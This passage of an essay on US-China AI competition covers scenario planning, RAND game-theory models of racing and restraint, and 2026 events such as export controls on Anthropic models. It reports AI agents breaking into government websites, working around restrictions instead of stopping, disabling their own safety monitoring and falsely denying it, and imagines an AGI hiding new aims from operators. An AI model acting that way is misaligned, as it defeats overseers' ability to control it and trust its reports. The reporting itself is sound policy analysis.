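| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, and strengthen cyber and biological defenses |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Either hold back, or use a brief lead to build safeguards |
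| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily, and push adoption at home and abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and on spreading the benefits |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Keep pace in research, and get American systems into foreign markets first |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Officials would start from the world they think most likely and test each proposal against it. They would then look for ways to limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, especially World 1, even if those worlds seem improbable. They would prefer policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse. The National Security Council would test existing policy against all eight worlds, and intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds were changing.

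Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials put the chance of superintelligence at 50 percent, the chance that copying is hard at 30 percent, and the chance that China is racing at 50 percent. If these are independent, World 1, which requires all three, has a probability of 7.5 percent. That is a weak basis for a Manhattan Project but enough to justify planning for one. The three are not really independent, though. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if America reaches superintelligence first, so World 2 could quickly become World 1.

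Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that copying is fairly easy and that the Chinese state is mostly pursuing other goals. That points to World 4 or World 8, depending on whether superintelligence is possible, and neither warrants a crash program. According to the essay, the case for holding back is somewhat stronger in World 4 than elsewhere, but doing so is risky because China might race in secret. America's large advantage in chips could still make copying harder later.

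This is a change from Sullivan's 2022 call for the largest possible lead. The strictest export controls now apply in only one of the eight worlds, and in World 7 controls might even do harm. But Sullivan still favors competing with China. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration's blueprint had been to "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry intensively. In *The Tech High Ground*, published that spring, Sullivan (2026) called technology the central front in the contest with China.

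Sullivan and Feldman's framework does not cover whether anyone can control a superintelligence. They treat loss of control as a risk to manage, and suggest that a later version might distinguish beneficial superintelligence from dangerous superintelligence. Beall and Wolfsthal would start with that distinction. If superintelligence is dangerous, reaching it first in World 1 is a catastrophe, and the policies that make this more likely are the wrong ones. Officials also can't simply pick a policy and have the industry follow. The essay notes that many leading American laboratories are already betting on superintelligence, whichever world Washington thinks it is in.

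### A warning from military education

Ben Zweibelson's article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026) uses "AGI" to mean superintelligence. Zweibelson wants the "Free World" to win the race to it but thinks that winning could destroy the winner. This is a more extreme form of the tension in Beall's testimony.

Zweibelson argues mainly by comparing AGI with nuclear weapons. A bomb does only what its makers designed it to do, so humans would be entirely to blame for a nuclear war. An AGI could adopt new aims and hide the change from its operators, who would not be clever enough to notice. It might attack a society without firing a shot, by wrecking its people's shared sense of what is real, which Zweibelson calls "phantasmal war". He asks officers to plan for a possible last war, after which humans could no longer make war, and names this outlook "techno-eschatology",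 from "eschatology", meaning beliefs about the end of the world.

In the article's opening scenario, an American AGI persuades the US government in 2030 to hand over the country's defenses. A Chinese AGI treats this as a threat and responds within 12 hours. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, setting humanity back to the seventeenth century.

Zweibelson's article contains no experiments and relies on fiction and on earlier writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Leopold Aschenbrenner. He assumes that AGI would overwhelm every defense, but James Fearon's work on nuclear retaliation gives good reason to doubt this. His practical advice is more conventional. He recommends export controls, secure laboratories, and the lead of one or two years that Aschenbrenner wanted, and says that three to six months may not be enough. By December 2026 the gap between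 the best public models was about three months, which by his own standard was too short to make the race safe.

He supports racing but also accepts much of the case against it. He warns that fear of a Chinese victory could push democracies into risks they would otherwise refuse, and that a careless winner might earn a "ring-side ticket to its own destruction".

### Jack Shanahan and an anonymous survey

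Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Joint AI Center that Beall helped launch. In September 2026 he and Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, wrote the foreword to a survey of national security practitioners. They advised building capacity inside and outside government to test AI systems, "rather than pouring resources into the capability race everyone is already running". Without that capacity, they argued, companies that ship faster will find out only afterwards whether control was failing. Shanahan and Reiner did not ask for a ban or a pause. Richard Danzig's objection to relying on a future AGI is not an argument for slowing down either.

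*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people, conducted between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87 percent had worked or were still working for the US government. Fifty-four percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation with China. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

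The most quoted result compares the risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 10 million deaths by 2050, that respondents would accept for AI leadership with the risk they think exists. Among the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, 61 percent put the actual risk at or above their own limit. Shanahan and Reiner call this "a majority of respondents", but only about 25 people, roughly a quarter of the full sample, clearly thought the risk too high. Another nine put it in the same range as their limit, and 22 put it below. The question also did not cover how much of that risk comes from racing.

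Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, which probably drew in people already worried about AI. Even so, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list "whether to race or restrain" among the respondents' disagreements. Some wanted to win the competition, and others would have moved money into arms control even if that reduced capability.

### Seniority, independence and the replies

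Mullen and Rice held some of the most senior posts in national security, but they and the other former officials above all spoke after leaving government. People still in office have been more guarded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that many of the survey's respondents were serving in government, but they answered anonymously. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), noted that respondents' strong support for mandatory regulation had not led to broad public calls for it.

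Some members of Congress have voiced doubts. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat at Beall's hearing, said nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until it is known to be safe, although he also wanted America to win. At a later briefing where Beall was a panelist, Representative Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", according to an article on Rep. Min's website.

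The evidence is also less independent than it looks. The Future of Life Institute organized the statement, funded the survey and paid for the Capitol meeting run by the Federation of American Scientists. Beall co-wrote Gladstone's 2024 report, testified in 2025 and signed the statement. These ties don't make the arguments wrong, but several documents may reflect the views of one fairly small network.

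Other people with similar experience want to compete harder. In fall 2025, Ben Buchanan, whom Foreign Affairs credits with crafting the Biden administration's AI strategy, feared that America's lead would erode. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins 2025) sets out what the country needs "to win the innovation race". In January 2026, a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), the witness promised to dispel "myths" that were leading policymakers toward "a losing path" against China.

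Neither was replying to the October statement. Mahnken warned that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. This is the objection the statement most needs to answer, but the statement is one sentence long and doesn't address it. Beall's answer is a treaty that both sides can verify, though he told Congress only that "maybe there could be a deal".

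## Late 2025 to April 2026: RAND models when racing pays and proposes preparing instead

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a mathematical model of the choice that divided Mahnken and Beall, between pressing ahead and agreeing on limits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, announced in a RAND newsletter on December 4, 2025, examines when a country gains by speeding up and when two rivals could both hold back. The researchers define AGI as technology that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and assume it would be a sharp break from existing AI.

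Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In it, police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both betray than if both stay silent.

### When speeding up pays

In the RAND model, two countries simultaneously choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one gets AGI first, and if both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. Four symbols represent the model's other quantities, and the values here are invented for illustration.

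| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | What a country gains if it gets AGI first | 100 |
| B | What a country gains if its rival gets AGI first and it adopts the technology later | 40 |
| x | The chance that a country at the baseline pace gets AGI first when its rival accelerates (always below 0.5) | 0.3 |
| c | The harm each country suffers if either one accelerates, for example from misuse, loss of control or war | 5 or 20 |

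If the rival is being careful, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. Being first is worth 60 more than being second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 12. Accelerating also brings the harm c on both countries, so the country is better off accelerating only if c is below 12. The general condition is (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will suffer the harm anyway. Accelerating too adds no further harm and raises a country's chance from 30 to 50 percent, which is again worth 12. So in this model, a country should always accelerate if it expects its rival to.

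| This country | Its rival | This country's payoff if c = 5 | This country's payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 77 | 62 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 53 | 38 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 65 | 50 |

When c is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 65 each, although both would have had 70 if they had been careful. When c is 20, it is a coordination game, in which each country does best by matching the other. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are then both stable, because neither country gains by switching alone.

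The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if the shared danger is fairly small compared with the prize. In the example, each country can lose at most 12 out of 70 to the dilemma, because if the loss were larger, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks that racing could kill millions of people is usually describing a coordination game. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman similarly call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" in *The Manhattan Trap*, and a forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also disputes the usual label. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. By RAND's reasoning, they are right if the danger is above the threshold and each government trusts the other to hold back.

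### What verification changes

RAND's payoffs imply that caution is the better choice if a country's confidence that its rival is being careful exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B) divided by c. With the numbers above and c at 20, that threshold is 12/20, or 60 percent. A government that was 50 percent confident would do better to accelerate, but inspections that raised its confidence to 70 percent would make caution the better choice. If c were 60, the threshold would be only 20 percent.

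When c is 5, even a government that is certain its rival is being careful gets more by accelerating (77) than by holding back (70). Verification can help only if it leads to a penalty for cheating, and in RAND's second model that penalty is the rival's own acceleration.

That model has many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress in AI: C each if both are careful and D each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns F and the careful country earns E. When each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual caution holds if:

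((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

If c is again 5 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, countries stay careful only if caution earns them about 0.8 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, caution has to earn 7 more. Abraham and colleagues therefore say that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. But when c is 20, the danger outweighs the prize and the effect can reverse. The countries would then stay careful even if accelerating earned up to 0.9 more per round when AGI was distant, and up to 8 more when it was close. Early returns probably favor accelerating, since a company that releases a better model sooner usually sells more.

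Each country can also respond to what the other has done. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both start carefully, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Suppose c is 5, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving per round, and all the interim returns are equal. A country that accelerates first gains its advantage of 12 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If the rival responds after one round, that advantage is worth 1.2 on average, which is less than the harm of 5, so the country does better by staying cautious. Both countries can therefore remain cautious with the same numbers that produced a prisoner's dilemma in the one-round game.

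This depends on catching the cheat quickly. If detection takes six rounds, AGI has a 47 percent chance of arriving first, so cheating is worth 5.6 and is the better choice. If a round lasted three months, inspectors would have to catch a violation within 15 months. If AGI had an even chance of arriving in each round, cheating would be the better choice even if the rival noticed after one round. An inspection system that would have been good enough in 2025 could therefore be too slow once AGI looked close.

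### Assumptions that drive the result

RAND's model makes the unusual assumption that if one country accelerates, both suffer the harm c even if the careful country gets AGI first. This is why caution is never the better choice against an accelerating rival. Suppose the harm came only if an accelerated project finished first. With the same example numbers, caution would then be the better choice whatever the rival did once c rose above 40, because a careful country would have a 30 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe by winning. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

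Tan's *The Suicide Region* offers a bleaker model, in which either side can move at any time. A catastrophe would hit both countries, so it doesn't affect the comparison between moving first and moving second, and they keep racing even though they recognize the danger. This plausibly explains why governments can acknowledge the risk of an AI catastrophe and speed up anyway. The explanation is less convincing if one country's restraint can reduce the danger.

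In RAND's repeated game, the countries' choices do not affect the probability that AGI arrives. Accelerating changes who gets AGI but not when, although supporters and opponents of racing usually agree that racing would bring AGI sooner. The model therefore leaves out one of the main drawbacks of a race, which is that everyone has less time to prepare.

It also assumes that the two countries expect the same payoffs and have the same information. Abraham and colleagues note that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building it first. Suppose China expects to gain 80 from adopting an American AGI, while the United States still expects only 40 from a Chinese one, and the harm c is 5. China would gain 4 by accelerating against a careful United States, which is less than c, so it would hold back if the United States did. But the United States would still gain by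 accelerating, and once it did, China would do better by following. One government's belief in a large first-mover advantage can start a race between the two countries, even if the belief is wrong.

### Philip Root adds sabotage, then shared risk

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper published on June 1, builds a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which each country either cooperates or sabotages the other. Both economies grow faster if both countries cooperate than if both sabotage, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it. This resembles the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called MAIM, except that Root treats it as worse for both countries than cooperation.

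In an example of the first game with invented numbers, each country gains 10 if both cooperate and 5 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gains 12 and its rival gains 3. A country therefore gains 2 more by sabotaging than by cooperating, whatever its rival does.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", the first problem on Mitre and Predd's list. In this version, a lead can bring military dominance as well as growth, so letting a rival get ahead is more dangerous. The next version has repeated rounds, and a later one allows preemptive strikes. Root finds that each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

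Repetition does not restore cooperation in Root's games, which is surprising because it usually makes cooperation easier and does so in Abraham and colleagues' model. Repetition helps when a country can punish cheating later, but a country may not get that chance if one breakthrough could leave it unable to respond. That may explain the result in Root's games, where wonder weapons are already available. The possibility of a first strike makes waiting even more dangerous.

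The final version adds risks that accumulate, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems, and these can make cooperation rational. In the invented example, suppose a country's sabotage leads to a leaked model, which adds half a percentage point to each year's chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 100. The expected loss in the first year is 0.5, much less than the 2 gained by sabotage. But nobody can recall a leaked model, so over ten years the expected loss grows to about 5. A government that looked that far ahead would no longer want to sabotage a cooperative rival.

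If both countries were already sabotaging each other, restraint by one would not remove the danger. They would need a way to stop together. Root's conclusion is also narrower than a case for slowing down. The cooperation he describes supports nonproliferation, which Washington and Beijing could pursue together while each still tried to reach AGI first.

Both models have two countries as players. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the pace of development, but in the United States competing private companies make most of those decisions, and Washington would have to restrain them even if both governments preferred caution. The models are most useful for identifying which assumption two people disagree about. They can't be used to determine whether c is 5 or 20, and nobody has measured it.

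### The Rideout strategy

On April 27, 2026, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND published a strategy called AGI Rideout. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to retaliate, which removes the need to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to get through the arrival of AGI similarly, whoever builds it first. They don't present Rideout as a way to win the race or slow it down.

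The RAND researchers oppose an all-out race partly because it depends on several things going right at once. An anonymous blog review, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), lists five assumptions that they question. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Assumption | Chance | Chance that it and all those above hold |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gets AGI first | 75% | 75% |
| The advantages arrive quickly | 60% | 45% |
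| Rivals take no destabilizing preventive action | 85% | 38% |
| The advantage is a lasting monopoly | 50% | 19% |
| The disruption to society stays manageable | 80% | 15% |

Each of these five is at least 50 percent likely, but the chance that all five hold is about 15 percent. Even if each were 80 percent likely, the chance that all five hold would be only about a third.

Simple multiplication requires that the assumptions be independent, and these are not. If AGI's benefits arrived quickly, a lasting monopoly would be more likely, but rivals would also have more reason to attack. Suppose quick benefits raise the chance of a monopoly from 50 to 80 percent and lower the chance that rivals hold back from 85 to 60 percent. The combined probability is then 17 percent, so in this case the links between the assumptions hardly change the result.

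A low combined probability doesn't prove that racing is wrong, because a 15 percent chance of an enormous gain could be worth taking if failure did little harm. Someone who mainly wants to stop China from dominating also may not need a lasting American monopoly. The same calculation also weakens the case for Rideout. If it depends on the defenses working, on intelligence agencies spotting new threats and on any Chinese lead being survivable, and each has an 80 percent chance, all three hold only about half the time. The main difference is what happens when an assumption fails. A country that has put everything into racing may have neglected its defenses, while one that has prepared is still better protected if AGI comes late or brings only a small advantage.

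Under Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient to disruption by hardening and dispersing facilities, building spare capacity and protecting key people. It would also develop countermeasures to an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. If China fielded AI-guided drone swarms, for example, the Pentagon would need to produce jammers or interceptors before China could exploit a temporary advantage. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium also relies on resilience, but combines it with formal promises of restraint.

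According to the blog review, Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, coordinated through the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office. The intelligence center would watch foreign AI development and warn of destabilizing military uses. The new bodies would aim to shorten the time between noticing a threat and having a response.

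In RAND's game model, preparations like these would raise B, the value of coming second. If they raised America's B from 40 to 80, its gain from accelerating would fall from 12 to 4. That is less than a harm of 5, so the United States would be willing to hold back if China did too. If both accelerated anyway, America's average payoff would still rise from 65 to 85. But hardening American data centers would not raise China's B, so China might keep racing.

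A later RAND paper on resilience to AI risk suggests that the country that leads at first might later fall behind. Suppose an early adopter gains 10 units a year from AI but loses 4 to accidents and attacks, while a more careful country starts two years later, gains 9 and loses 1. The careful country starts 12 units behind, closes the gap by 2 a year and catches up six years after it starts. This holds only if the early lead does not speed up later gains.

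### Practical objections

The blog review praises Rideout's diagnosis but doubts that the government could carry out the proposal. It argues that new defense agencies often add delays and turf battles, and that the paper gives too little evidence that the proposed ones would be faster. The doubt is reasonable, especially since the proposal is meant to speed things up. The Pentagon could first give the same jobs to existing offices and see whether that works.

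The review also argues that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves about intelligence. One of their objections to MAIM is that they doubt a state could tell when a rival was about to reach AGI, but their own intelligence center would have to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. The review's objection is weaker here, because physical weapons have to be built, and armies usually test them and train soldiers to use them, which spies and satellites can observe. Cyber weapons are harder to spot because their first visible use may be the attack itself.

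Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout relatively low-cost, but the review rightly questions this. Companies own most of the data centers, and spare sites that sit idle in normal times are expensive. Unless the government paid for them, a company that built spare sites would be at a disadvantage against one that did not. Beijing might also see hardened data centers as preparation for a bid for dominance, an objection that applies to Mazarr's plan too.

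### If the leader's AI improves itself

A more serious problem for Rideout is that the leader's advantage might grow too fast for anyone to ride out if the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and Khoja describe occurred. According to the blog review, riding out the transition might "merely postpone strategic irrelevance".

Suppose two rivals' AI systems improve in the same way, but the leader starts six months earlier. Each system's ability first doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. When the rival starts, the leader's system is twice as capable. Two years after the leader started, it is about nine times as capable, and five months later more than 400 times. Countermeasures that take a year to build would be obsolete before they were ready.

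The need for factories and experiments, which Mazarr stresses, would probably interrupt this process, but a large and growing lead could arise well before that happened. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines when economic feedback can turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting limit on a rival's ability to compete. It warns that a government can overreact to a lead that would have faded or underestimate one that will last. Rideout risks underestimating a lasting lead.

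James Fearon's argument about nuclear retaliation suggests that a country following Rideout could still deter invasion with enough surviving submarines, even if its rival had much better AI. It might be unable to compete economically or defend its allies, but it would survive as a state. Under Rideout, American companies would not have to slow down, so the United States could still be the first to have AI that improves itself. The objection therefore shows that preparation may not be enough, but it is a weak argument against preparing.

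Loss of control is harder to withstand because some of the protections might help an escaped AI. Dispersed data centers with backup power are difficult for China to disable, but they could also be difficult for the American government to shut down. Engineers would have to give authorized people a way to stop the systems that saboteurs could not use.

By September 2026, other RAND work treated whether a decisive lead was possible as an open question. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND strategy called Freedom of Action, which advises the government to spend money on keeping its options open. It lists five uncertainties: how soon AI becomes too dangerous, whether people can coexist with it, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone can suppress AI programs by controlling technology. Acting alone might make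 sense if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States could keep it, but no single country can dictate terms if others can catch up.

The RAND strategy compares seven approaches, including American dominance, joint development with China and a global moratorium. Like Rideout, the approach called Preparedness emphasizes absorbing AI incidents and recovering from them, but it adds informal coordination, independent tests and phased releases. In the most extreme approach, the United States would build scattered, self-sustaining settlements to keep some people alive and in control of their own lives if every attempt at prevention had failed and coexistence was impossible.

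Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles the Acceleration approach, which relies on markets and competition to produce safety along the way. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes. RAND's Freedom of Action strategy would fund AI safety research, emergency plans and tools for checking whether countries keep an agreement. Developing those tools early would be useful even to a government that did not yet want a treaty, because the work could take years and AGI might leave little time for it.

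## May to December 2026: Washington restrains some American models and talks to Beijing

Washington had already restrained some American models by September 2026, when Jack Clark compared American AI policy to a car with no money spent on brakes. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. Trump and Xi had also agreed to resume talks on AI, two years after the failed meeting in Geneva. Officials had no overall plan for slowing the race and mostly reacted to one alarm at a time, sometimes because they feared China and sometimes because they feared the technology.

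### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

In late May Trump abruptly postponed signing an order on early government access to the most capable models, after the White House had already invited AI executives, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. David Sacks and others had argued that a 90-day review would help China. On June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical order that cut the review period from the 90 days in earlier drafts to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

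Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may let officials help choose those partners. If a new model could find flaws in hospital software, the government and some hospitals would have a head start over criminals in finding the flaws and could begin fixing them.

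The order was motivated by fear of what people, including foreign rivals, could do with the technology. Trump wrote that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations" and promised to protect American inventions from theft by adversaries. The order does not address loss of control, and it would cover a model that tried to escape its operators only if the model was also good at hacking.

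The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a national security law site, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In November they were still refusing to release details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

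Both criticisms can be right, because a company may agree to a request that no court would enforce if it fears what officials will do if it refuses. Anthropic gave the industry a reason for that fear ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had two versions of its best model. It sold Fable 5 to the public with guardrails that sent questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those guardrails, and Anthropic planned to offer it only to selected organizations for cybersecurity work. On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed an export license to give any foreign national access to either model. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut both models down for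 everyone that night.

Amazon had raised the alarm, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The company's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the guardrails, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a day before the order. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. It said that no developer could make guardrails impossible to bypass, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

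On June 26 the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on protocols for future models, and report malicious use. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The problem was misuse, so he was using the word differently from AI researchers.

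Officials said they were worried about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. The main motive was therefore fear of rivals, heightened by fear of what the models could do. But a way around the guardrails would help American criminals just as much, and export controls do nothing to stop them. Lutnick probably used export controls because he had no law designed for the purpose.

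Hostility to Anthropic may also have played a part. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the government was acting on safety concerns or trying to "crush a company it dislikes". OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, yet on June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

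The legal case for the controls was weak. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model running on American servers. Commerce could in principle have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that no statute authorized the controls.

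People who put competition with China first also objected. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign markets. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. The controls probably had little direct effect on the race. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales, but the controls did not bar it from training its next model.

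### A hawk's case for regulation

Martijn Rasser is a vice president at SCSP, the institute that had asked for AGI moonshots in January 2025, though he wrote in his own name. He wants Congress to create an agency that can judge whether a model is dangerous, and to give it the legal power to act on what it finds. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. In an emergency it would take 72 hours to check a specific claim, such as Amazon's, and could then issue a temporary order. Any order would lapse unless the agency explained it in writing within 30 days.

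Rasser's remedies depend on how serious the problem is:

| What reviewers find | What the agency could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the guardrails | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who mean harm | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more record-keeping |
| A high-risk ability behind guardrails that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the company fixes the problem |
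| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

Amazon's discovery could belong in the first or third row, depending on how much harm Fable 5 could do without its guardrails. The government has not published enough for outsiders to tell which.

His technical staff would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office formerly called the AI Safety Institute. The center has carried out more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 employees and has received about $30 million since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would cost $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter.

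He defends all this as a way to compete with China. Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good, so a foreign company that fears another overnight shutdown has a reason to switch. Customers can plan for a scheduled review. This is a good answer to Stratfor's worry, but a 30-day review added to a company's own tests would still use up a third of a three-month lead. Rasser expects the review and the tests to run mostly at the same time.

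A larger weakness of his proposal is that the agency, like the officials carrying out the June order, would usually see a model only shortly before its release. By then the model may already have spent months in testing, and some of the year's worst incidents happened during testing.

### Agents on government websites

In September the public learned that AI agents had been breaking into outside systems during tests. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had reached American and Australian government websites. One had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister said the direct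 effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On October 9 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

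Eleven days later OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

None of these incidents was a full loss of control, because people could stop the agents once they noticed. But noticing and reporting the incidents could take months. On the Institute for Security and Technology's five-level warning scale, the incidents look like level 3, a consistent pattern, and the false denial might be level 4 if the agent meant to deceive. The incidents are stronger evidence than the blackmail experiments of 2025, because the websites were real and nobody had designed the situations to provoke misbehavior.

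The New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives, to keep releases on schedule, had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. This supports Miles Brundage's claim that competition leads developers to cut corners. The competition here was mainly among American companies, so a larger American lead over China might not have helped.

### September: two pledges, a "hoax" and an accord

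On September 12 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI business, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but made no similar promises. Amodei's motive was mainly fear of the technology, but fear of China also shaped his terms, since he wanted tighter chip controls as well.

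OpenAI then went further. It paused training of its most capable models on September 25, and three days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. By November 17 it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The delay of a few weeks was a modest slowdown, though it may have been long enough to fix the earlier model's problems.

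Voluntary restraint also carries legal risk. Four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the slowdown was illegal coordination among competitors. Even if the suit fails, it gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against joint safety pledges. Congress could exempt such pledges from antitrust law, but Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

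Trump called the safety warnings a "hoax" in September. On September 19 he announced an "AI Force" and said he would appoint an AI czar. He blamed Democrats for the rising concern about AI and wrote that his administration would not "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry", as Lau and colleagues report. Ten days later he signed a safety accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business.

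The accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promised four layers of protection: internal controls, a dedicated oversight team, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to review their findings. According to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks treated it as the solution, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

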